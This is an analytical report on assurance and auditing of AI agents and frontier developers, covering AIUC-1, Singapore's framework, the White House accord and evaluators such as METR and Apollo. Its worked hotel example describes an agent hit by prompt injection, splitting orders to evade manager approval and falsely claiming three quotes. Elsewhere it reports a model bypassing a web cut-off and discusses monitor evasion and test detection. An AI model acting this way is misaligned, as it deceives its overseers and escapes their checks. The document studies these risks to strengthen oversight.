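- The agent has its own *identity*, so it doesn't use a manager's login, and *permissions* to read stock levels and order from approved suppliers. It cannot add a supplier or change anyone's bank details.
- *Spending limits* allow up to £5,000 per order and £60,000 per day.
- At *approval points*, the agent must wait for a manager. These cover larger orders and any price rise of more than 2%.
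- *Logs* record each message, quote, order and approval.
- A *shutdown procedure* lets staff pause the agent, withdraw its permissions and order by hand.

A fraudster emails the agent an invoice with hidden instructions to send future payments to a new bank account. Planting instructions in material that an AI system reads is called *prompt injection*. The agent tries to follow the instructions, but it has no permission to change bank details, so the attempt fails and is logged. Later the agent confuses towels with boxes of towels and tries to order £50,000 worth. The order goes to a manager, who rejects it.

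These controls work whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour. The agent can't change the bank details whether it was tricked, confused or pursuing a goal of its own, so the hotel chain doesn't need to know which. Limits also reduce the damage from a fault that nobody notices. An agent that placed a £4,000 order every two minutes would spend £120,000 an hour, but the daily limit would stop it after half an hour.

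The inventory is less reliable. If one hotel's manager connects a different agent to a company credit card, the inventory will not include it unless somebody scans the network or reads the card statements. A quarter of EY's respondents said they couldn't detect this kind of agent.

A hotel needs £18,000 of linen. Managers usually take three days to approve large orders, and the hotel will run out in two. The agent places four orders of £4,500. Each order is within the agent's permissions and limits, so nothing stops them, even though the agent has evaded the managers' approval. A rule that adds up all orders to the same supplier over a week would catch this, but only if someone thought of it in advance.

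The agent also switches to a cheaper cleaning fluid that gives the housekeepers rashes. It has followed its instructions exactly, and the log contains nothing unusual. The problem is the goal the chain gave it, and none of the controls checks whether "lowest price" adequately describes what the hotels want.

One supplier's selling agent learns that the purchasing agent accepts any price rise of up to 2%, so it raises the price of a £1,000 weekly order by 2% each time. By the 52nd order the price is about £2,750, still well below the spending limit, and the chain has paid about £90,000 over the year instead of £52,000. Each log contains 51 small, permitted increases. Neither agent broke a rule, and the companies running them may not have intended the result.

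Finally, the agent asks a manager to approve a £9,000 order and describes the price as the lowest of three quotes, although it asked only one supplier. The manager could discover this by checking the log, which contains a single request for a quote. But a manager who gets 80 approval requests a day will probably read only the agent's summary. In that case the approval, which was supposed to be an independent check, relies on the agent's honesty.

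When the chain pauses the agent, it discovers that this doesn't cancel orders already placed and that two hotels no longer have anyone who knows how to order breakfast supplies. It should have rehearsed the shutdown, as AIUC's *Response to Consultation* advises. AIUC submitted the response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

### Singapore's framework

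Two public documents describe most of the hotel chain's controls. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, one of the first government guides of its kind. It is voluntary and covers four subjects.

A company first decides whether a task suits an agent and limits the agent's access to tools and data. It then assigns responsibility to named people and chooses the points where a human must approve an action. The framework warns about *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a system that has worked well before. The manager with 80 requests faces this danger. Next, the company applies technical controls and runs tests, including tests of several agents working together. Lastly, it tells users what the agent can do and trains them to supervise it.

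The first step in Singapore's framework is welcome, because toolkits from the earlier period rarely covered whether a company should use a system at all. The framework also covers agents that interact, which many governance packages leave out. But nobody certifies companies against it. A consultancy can use it to outline a service, and the client can report that it follows the framework without providing evidence that an outsider could check.

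### AIUC-1 and the return of testing

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard with a certificate. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 controls in the January 2026 version under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

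Many of the controls would be familiar to an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Companies must write an acceptable use policy, check their suppliers and name someone responsible for each change. But five controls require qualified outsiders to test the agent at least every three months. The tests cover harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, risks the client has defined, invented facts, and *tool calls*, the commands an agent uses to act on other software. Another control requires outside testers to attack the system, for example with prompt injection.

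Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits companies against the standard, says it "pairs the documentation with technical testing of the agent itself". Auditors review the code, settings and logs of the system in use, and the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. Sensiba has an interest in praising the standard, but the standard does differ from ISO/IEC 42001, for which an auditor can grant a certificate without testing any model.

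Agents probably brought testing back because their mistakes are easier to recognise. People can argue for years about whether a hiring tool is fair, but an agent that refunds £1,000 when it is allowed to refund only up to £100 has clearly failed, and a tester can try to reproduce the failure. Such a failure may also cost the company money within minutes, which gives the buyer a reason to pay for testing.

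AIUC's own example is an unauthorised refund. The company being assessed shows the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the transaction limits, the records of tool calls and any human approval step it has chosen to require. An independent tester then tries to make the agent take forbidden actions or read restricted data. The report records what counted as a pass, what the tester found, what the company fixed and the result of the retest. For the hotel chain, a tester would send the agent the hidden bank instructions to check whether it follows them.

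In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four to obtain the certificate, for its own agent platform, aIQ Capture. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, covering invented facts, prompt injection and other problems, but KPMG does not give the results. If, for example, 150 of the tests concerned prompt injection and the agent passed them all, KPMG could be 95% confident that the agent fails against fewer than about 2% of such attacks (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), provided the tests resemble real attacks. That would be useful to know, but an agent that met 1,000 attacks a month might still fail 20 times.

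KPMG also joined the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape the standard. Bramwell reports in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* that KPMG had been selling its own AI assurance since September 2025, including frameworks to "monitor agent behavior". KPMG therefore holds the certificate, advises on the standard behind it and sells related services.

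### The accountants' version

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC in October 2026. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call their product the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

It combines AIUC-1 with a *SOC 2 examination*, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other areas such as privacy and confidentiality. Large customers already ask many software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The examination can show that a supplier restricts access to its systems, but it was not designed to test whether an agent will obey an instruction hidden in an invoice. The technical tests are meant to check this, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says they are repeated every quarter. Avani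 Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells such work, and calls the offering "a promising step" that still depends on the assessors' expertise and independence.

The product was in a pilot phase in late 2026, and the Journal of Accountancy expected a full launch in early 2027. The AICPA was also revising the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by mid-January. KPMG told clients to expect the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. If they do, accounting firms could examine some AI controls even for clients that don't buy the technical tests.

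Quarterly retests are a clear improvement on the bank's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which stayed valid when a supplier replaced the model behind the chatbot. But if a supplier replaced an agent's model the day after a retest, outsiders might not test the new one for three months. AIUC-1 requires the company to run its own tests before a change that needs formal approval. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that any change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions should prompt a targeted reassessment.

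The more serious doubt is about how the work is divided. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says that AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the detailed report. BSI, which publishes British standards, also sells the audit of a company's policies and controls.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas an independent body such as UKAS does this for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The client also chooses its auditor and which agent to certify.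 A hotel chain, for example, could certify the purchasing agent at head office and leave out the one on a hotel manager's credit card.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. This is a better incentive than Arthur Andersen had at Enron, but it applies only to clients that buy the insurance and only to losses the policy covers. The housekeepers' rashes might lead to a claim, but a year of gradual price increases probably would not.

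### Which agent risks pass the survival test

The table applies the survival test to four risks, using Singapore's framework and the January 2026 version of AIUC-1. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, so later versions may cover more.

| Concern | Does the offering name it? | Is there a procedure or measure? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | Yes, in both | Permissions, limits and approval points; quarterly outside tests under AIUC-1 | Yes, if the client shares the test report |
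| Interaction between agents | In Singapore's framework, but in none of AIUC-1's controls | Advice to test agents together | Neither requires public evidence |
| Misaligned goals | Only indirectly, as actions that conflict with "declared objectives" | Restrictions on what the agent can do | Only whether the restrictions work |
| Deception | AIUC-1 covers deceptive content in an agent's outputs | Quarterly outside tests of outputs | Partly; the tests need not cover an agent that hides its actions from its supervisors |

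Unauthorised action is the easiest risk for an outsider to check, because anyone with the test report and access to the agent could repeat the tests. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

Interaction between agents is harder to test because each company controls only its own side, so the hotel chain can't test its supplier's selling agent. AIUC acknowledges the problem and recommended to the Financial Stability Board that tests cover agents' dealings with one another. Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 maps to a list of threats to agents from OWASP, a software security group. That list includes insecure communication between agents, but the mapping does not require anyone to test for it.

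Misaligned goals get little attention. AIUC-1 requires companies to keep an agent's actions consistent with its declared objectives. This would catch a purchasing agent that started trading shares, but not the agent that split its linen order, since that agent was pursuing its declared objective. Testers could look for this behavior by giving agents tasks in which breaking the spirit of a rule helps them succeed, as some evaluators of frontier models already do. A hotel chain could run a simple version by slowing approvals, letting stock run low and checking whether the agent splits the order.

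Testers still check for deception, but only in the narrower sense of whether an agent gives customers false information. That is worth checking, but developers who follow the EU code must also consider whether a model deceives the people who oversee it or performs worse on a test than it could. An agent might behave well in every quarterly test but differently in normal use. Comparing test results with logs of that use could reveal the difference, but only if the logs record what the agent did and not just what it reported.

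The Financial Stability Board's draft suggested recording an agent's written reasoning, but according to its own annex, this reasoning may not reflect the steps the model actually took. AIUC therefore sensibly recommends keeping records of the agent's actions, such as the documents it retrieved, the commands it sent, the permissions it used and the approvals it received, and treating its explanations as unverified. In the hotel example, the record of a single quote request is better evidence than anything the agent wrote about its search.

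AIUC-1 also covers catastrophic misuse, which IBM's consulting service does not. Two of its controls require documented guardrails against using an AI system for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that buys agents from a certified supplier may now see these risks listed among those the supplier must address. But neither control requires outside testers, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in this part of the standard.

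### Errors in the firms' own reports

The consultancies' own use of AI is a small test of their controls. In July 2025 the Australian government's employment department published an independent assurance review that it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review covered the computer system that helps to penalise benefit claimants who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies welfare law, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including an invented book attributed to a real law professor. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

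The department published a corrected version in October. It disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept only 127 of the original 141 sources, and stated that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references had been wrong, agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and said it had resolved the matter with the client. In the same week, Deloitte announced its deal to give Claude to 470,000 staff.

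A second case came to light in November 2025. The government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to staff its health service. The Independent, a local news site, found at least four false citations in the plan. Deloitte's Canadian firm stood by its recommendations and promised to correct the citations. It said staff had not used AI to write the report, but had used it selectively to support a small number of research citations.

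In February 2026 it emerged that KPMG Australia had fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat on an internal test, part of a course on using AI. The firm had caught more than two dozen staff cheating with AI since the previous July. Its chief executive said it was struggling to keep up with how quickly people had adopted the technology. KPMG found these cases itself, so its monitoring worked to some extent.

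In *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, Germer (2026) cites recent failures at large firms as evidence that AI has deeply problematic features for auditing. The Deloitte cases support the narrower conclusion that human review failed. Language models were known to invent references, and anyone could have caught these by looking them up. Consultancies recommend this same control when they tell clients to put a person at an approval point. Deloitte's reviewers, like the hotel manager, may have had a plausible document and little time.

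The cases do not show that Deloitte's advice was wrong. A recommendation to hire more nurses may be sound even if one of the studies cited for it does not exist. But outsiders cannot easily assess the firm's assurance that the findings were unaffected, because readers use references to judge whether a finding has support. If removing 14 of them changed nothing, either the remaining sources were enough or the findings had depended little on the references.

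The cases also do not show how often such errors happen, or whether reports written without AI contain fewer of them. Rudge could check Deloitte's references because the Australian government had published the report. Most consultancy reports go only to the client, who may not check the references, having paid for the report partly to avoid doing the research.

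## Outside auditors for frontier AI developers, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (which the White House later listed as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Each company promised to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Until then, non-profits and government institutes had done most of the outside testing of the most capable models, so the accord could give accounting firms and consultancies a new line of work.

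### The four layers

The accord's text, as WebIndia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces it, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. They cover areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and are also meant to stop models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
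2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the control teams and the auditors, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

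The text therefore includes catastrophic risk from the start, unlike most earlier governance products. Its list is shorter than the one in the EU's code for general-purpose models. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and the manipulation of large populations, though the word "like" lets a company add them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Trump also seemed to doubt that outsiders could do much, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

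Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several signatories already had some of the layers. These did not always work. OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its models, which was behind a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to cut it off from the web. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI ignored concerns that staff raised about the security of its models months before the breach. If so, OpenAI needed someone who could make managers listen to such concerns at least as much as it needed another control.

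### How this differs from a financial audit

The four layers closely follow the way large companies control their accounts. Staff who handle money work under controls, internal auditors check the controls, an outside firm audits the company, and an audit committee of the board oversees all of them. The accord copies these roles but leaves out most of the rules that go with them:

| | Accounts of a large US listed company | AI models under the accord |
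|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Approvals, reconciliations and limits on access, judged against a published framework | Monitoring of models, judged against standards that the companies have yet to write |
| Internal check | Internal audit department | A dedicated team |
| Outside auditor | A registered firm that a public regulator inspects | Any independent "auditor or evaluator" |
| Conclusion | An opinion with reasonable assurance | No stated form or level of assurance |
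| Board committee | Independent directors hire and oversee the auditor | Independent committee oversees the auditor; no rule on who chooses it |
| Publication | The opinion appears with the accounts | No duty to publish anything |
| Penalties | Civil and criminal | None |

Financial audits and the accord's audits differ most in what the auditor examines. Financial auditors test a company's controls and also give an opinion on the accounts. They can ask the bank whether the cash is there. The accord's auditor assesses only whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", an arrangement that fits Michael Power's phrase "the control of control". The developer does not have to give the auditor any claim about a model to confirm or reject, such as that the model cannot help a novice make a pathogen.

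Suppose a developer uses software that watches its AI agents and flags suspicious actions for staff to review. (The figures are invented.) An auditor finds that the software ran all year and that staff reviewed every flag within a day, so the control operated as intended. Testers then make an agent take 200 forbidden actions, and the software flags only 120. At that rate, an agent that made five separate attempts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one past the software (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92).

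The second finding matters much more than the first, and it is unclear whether the accord requires anyone to look for it. Whether a detector that misses 40% of forbidden actions is operating as intended depends on what the company intended. If the company promised in its standards to catch 95% of such actions, the auditor has to report a failure, but if it promised only to "monitor agent activity", the auditor can pass the software without planting anything.

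### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan lists what the White House then announced:

| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor; set up its own team to watch over model safety; publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

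The last commitment is weaker than the others. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

Companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, which is an odd order. In a financial audit, the criteria exist first, and an auditor can turn down the job if it doubts they are suitable. Here the auditor may have to sign up without knowing what it will check. Hiring early could help, since the auditor can object to a vague standard while the company is still writing it. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later be judging partly its own work.

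No date has been set for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having assessed a model or a control. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the announcement did not define the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, and that the companies will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Working through one group could help the six companies agree on minimum standards, but it could also let the least willing company hold the others back.

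Semafor, which first reported the deadlines, said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems right in one respect, because nobody could have said before 3 December that a signatory was late, and from 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

### Who has been hired so far

The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted the day after the signing. Reports of the December meeting did not name an auditor for any company either. By then, two of the six companies had made their own arrangements with outside evaluators. The other four, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, do not appear to have announced any under the accord.

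Anthropic was the first to choose outside auditors, picking Accenture, METR and SecureBio in September, before the accord existed. Engadget, in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (2026), called Accenture's role "third-party". However, Accenture sells work built on Anthropic's models, so it is arguably a user of them, which would make its evaluation a second-party assessment, like a large customer's inspection of a supplier. Such an inspection can be strict, because the customer suffers if the product fails, but Accenture also earns money each time another client adopts the product. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned more generally whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

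OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and presented them as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- *Apollo Research*, which studies deception by AI models, will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training gave the models an incentive to work against their developers, whether hard tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
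- *METR* will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the access it has. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- *Goodfire*, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside the models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
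- *Transluce* is the fourth.

METR's assessment of the monitoring comes closest to the accord's third layer. Apollo's last question is also about detection, but its first three are about the models themselves, which is more than the accord asks for. Goodfire's job is harder to call an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which could be a sign of independence. Still, an accounting firm that had just discussed selling itself to a client would struggle to convince anyone that it could audit that client.

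None of the four is an accounting firm or a consultancy. OpenAI may still hire one by the end of the year, because the December commitment refers to an "external auditor" and no longer mentions evaluators. It may also decide that it has already done what it promised, since the accord can be read either way.

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Under the November agreements, however, access depends on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

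### Nobody has defined an independent auditor

The accord calls for independent assessments but does not specify who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, identified this gap, which may be the accord's main weakness. Desai warns that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour, and customers would struggle to tell them apart.

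A developer could, for example, hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope for the audit and receive a favourable report. The accord does not prohibit this, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's limits would seldom apply.

Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships before the work begins, published methods and an independent review of the assessor's work. Schellman, which sells such assessments, would probably benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. That is a reason to question how much weight Desai gives to accreditation, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord.

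With disclosure alone, the developer would still choose and pay its assessor. The six signatories could copy part of the Gujarat experiment fairly cheaply. For example, they could pay into a common fund and let someone outside the industry assign evaluators from an approved list. The assignment could hardly be random, as it was in Gujarat, because there are so few qualified evaluators, and a developer might reasonably object to giving its secrets to a team it had not vetted. Repeat tests would be easier to arrange, since a second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same model.

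EY's briefing on the accord is for company boards in general, though most companies have not signed the accord and do not train frontier models. Duggan, who works in EY's risk consulting practice, presents the accord as an opportunity for boards to strengthen AI governance "through more active oversight". This turns the accord's fourth layer into general advice for any board, and EY sells both consulting and assurance to boards that follow it. It would be useful if boards began asking their AI suppliers who had audited them. EY also has a more direct interest, because it already audits the accounts of Google's owner and Meta, which both now need an auditor for their models.

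### Five kinds of candidate

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined who could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a task close to the auditor's role under the accord. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to add costs, create some risk to the company's secrets and possibly damage its reputation. They also found that consultancies' AI teams rarely focus on frontier AI.

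Five kinds of organisation could plausibly take the work:

| Candidate | What it brings | What it mostly lacks | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms, such as EY and KPMG | Established rules on evidence, independence and quality review | Experience of testing frontier models | Other fees from the developer, and alliances to sell its products |
| Consultancies and systems integrators, such as Accenture | Large staffs and knowledge of how companies use models | AI teams that work on frontier AI | Income from installing the developer's models |
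| AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI | Practice in auditing algorithms under a law | Work on dangerous capabilities, since much of their practice concerns bias and platforms | Reliance on a few large clients |
| Security assessors, such as Schellman | Accredited methods for checking access, logs and controls | Tests for biological risk or deception | Repeat business from the same client |
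| Technical evaluators, such as METR and Apollo | Tests of dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour | Shared professional rules and large staffs | Reliance on the developer for access |

Technical evaluators are the only group here that works mainly on the risks in the accord's first layer. Unlike an accounting firm, a non-profit evaluator may not need a developer's money, but it does need the developer's permission to evaluate an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes a report can stop inviting the evaluator back.

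*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risk from AI. The movement's beliefs could influence which dangers an evaluator looks for and how alarming a result seems. But they would probably make the evaluator stricter about catastrophic risk, whereas fees tend to make an auditor more lenient. A developer could reasonably want evaluators with a range of views, but rejecting everyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously would exclude most of the people who have spent years learning to test for it.

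Desai argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. In the earlier monitoring software example, technical evaluators might design the 200 forbidden actions and count how many the software caught. An accounting firm or security assessor might check that the developer supplied the same version it uses every day, that the logs were complete, and that serious cases reached the board committee. The AIUC-1 certificate already combines the two kinds of work, though for ordinary business AI agents.

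The technical half may be harder to supply. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A financial auditor can use much the same procedures on next year's accounts, but a test that challenges this year's model may be too easy for the next one, or the next model may detect that it is being tested. If developers hire large consultancies mainly because these firms can supply enough people by 31 December, those people may have little to do except check paperwork.

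### A proposed scale for frontier audits

Eight months before the accord, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors proposed a way to make such audits comparable. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines the practice as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep but secure access to the developer's unpublished information.

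The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The proposal treats the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top levels depend partly on technology that does not exist yet.

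Like the accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance, the scale is meant to stop readers from mistaking a brief look for a thorough one. It also covers how much the conclusion relies on the company having told the truth, which financial auditors seldom have to address so bluntly. An auditor who reads only the documents that a developer selects has a weak basis for a conclusion if the developer has left out the worst ones.

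The accord does not use this scale or any other. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI looks most like the lower levels, because it is limited in time and OpenAI controls access, though it is still far more than a questionnaire. If each signatory had to state the level of its audit, customers could at least compare Google's audit with Meta's.

Companies could treat the lowest level of the scale as the target, much as a developer of hiring software may treat a ratio of 0.80 as the definition of fairness. The proposal can't prevent that. Somebody with power over the companies, such as a regulator, an insurer or a very large customer, would have to ask for a higher level.

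### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the best example so far of what a technical reviewer with inside access can learn. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

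Faster AI progress is a safety concern because it leaves less time to test each model and to notice when something is going wrong. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. METR reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and said the report understated the acceleration.

An audit of Anthropic's procedures might well have missed this. An auditor could have confirmed that the right people wrote the August report, that managers approved it and that the company published it on time, without learning that the report made progress seem slower than it was. METR found the problem because it examined what the report described.

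On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement came five days after METR's assessment, but the timing does not show that METR caused it. Anthropic's stated basis also leaves some disagreement with METR, which had estimated a large speed-up from existing data.

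Readers cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, since details of how AI accelerates research would be valuable to competitors, and spreading them could make the problem worse. But Anthropic also has commercial reasons to keep these details private, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction each reason explains.

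The concern clearly meets two conditions of the survival test, because METR names it and attaches a measure to it. It only partly meets the third, because the public can read the conclusion but not most of the best evidence for it. A second evaluator or a government body could review the unredacted evidence and report whether it supports METR's figure, without publishing anything that would help a competitor, but no rule in the accord provides for such a review.

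Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is meant to limit the damage from redactions. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Unlike a clean certificate, the reports would show readers where the gaps are, although readers still could not repeat the work.

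### The dispute over three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, who know which tests the company skipped and which results surprised people. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

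OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

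These accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator could pass on material that the company had not cleared, and a company could apply a confidentiality rule more strictly to people whose disclosures it disliked. An outsider cannot decide between the accounts from the public statements, which do not establish what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed or how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

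The effect on other employees may be the same whoever is right. A researcher who is unsure which conversations with METR are allowed has a strong reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator and whom to ask when unsure. Financial auditors have more protection, because US rules forbid a listed company's directors and officers from misleading or improperly pressuring its auditor. The accord contains no similar rule about AI evaluators.

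Apollo's agreement, signed five weeks after the dismissals, bars it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if an employee warns Apollo about something that left no record, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

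### What the bills in Congress say about evaluators

None of the accord's gaps is hard to fill by law, but Congress has not yet done so. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals to regulate frontier AI as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

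- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

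The SAFE AI Act differs most from the accord, because the developer would not choose or pay the evaluator working in its offices. The evaluator would still need enough expertise to understand what they saw, and the government would compete for the same few experts as the developers, METR and now the consultancies. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one then before Congress.

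Licensing could exclude auditors that have no relevant skill or that earn most of their money from the developer they audit. But a regulator that copied the licensing rules for accountants might also exclude a small non-profit such as METR, which has the skill but lacks the formal credentials, and leave the field to large firms that have never tested a frontier model. A better rule would probably license people for particular tasks, so that an expert in biological risk would not need to know how to audit a board committee.
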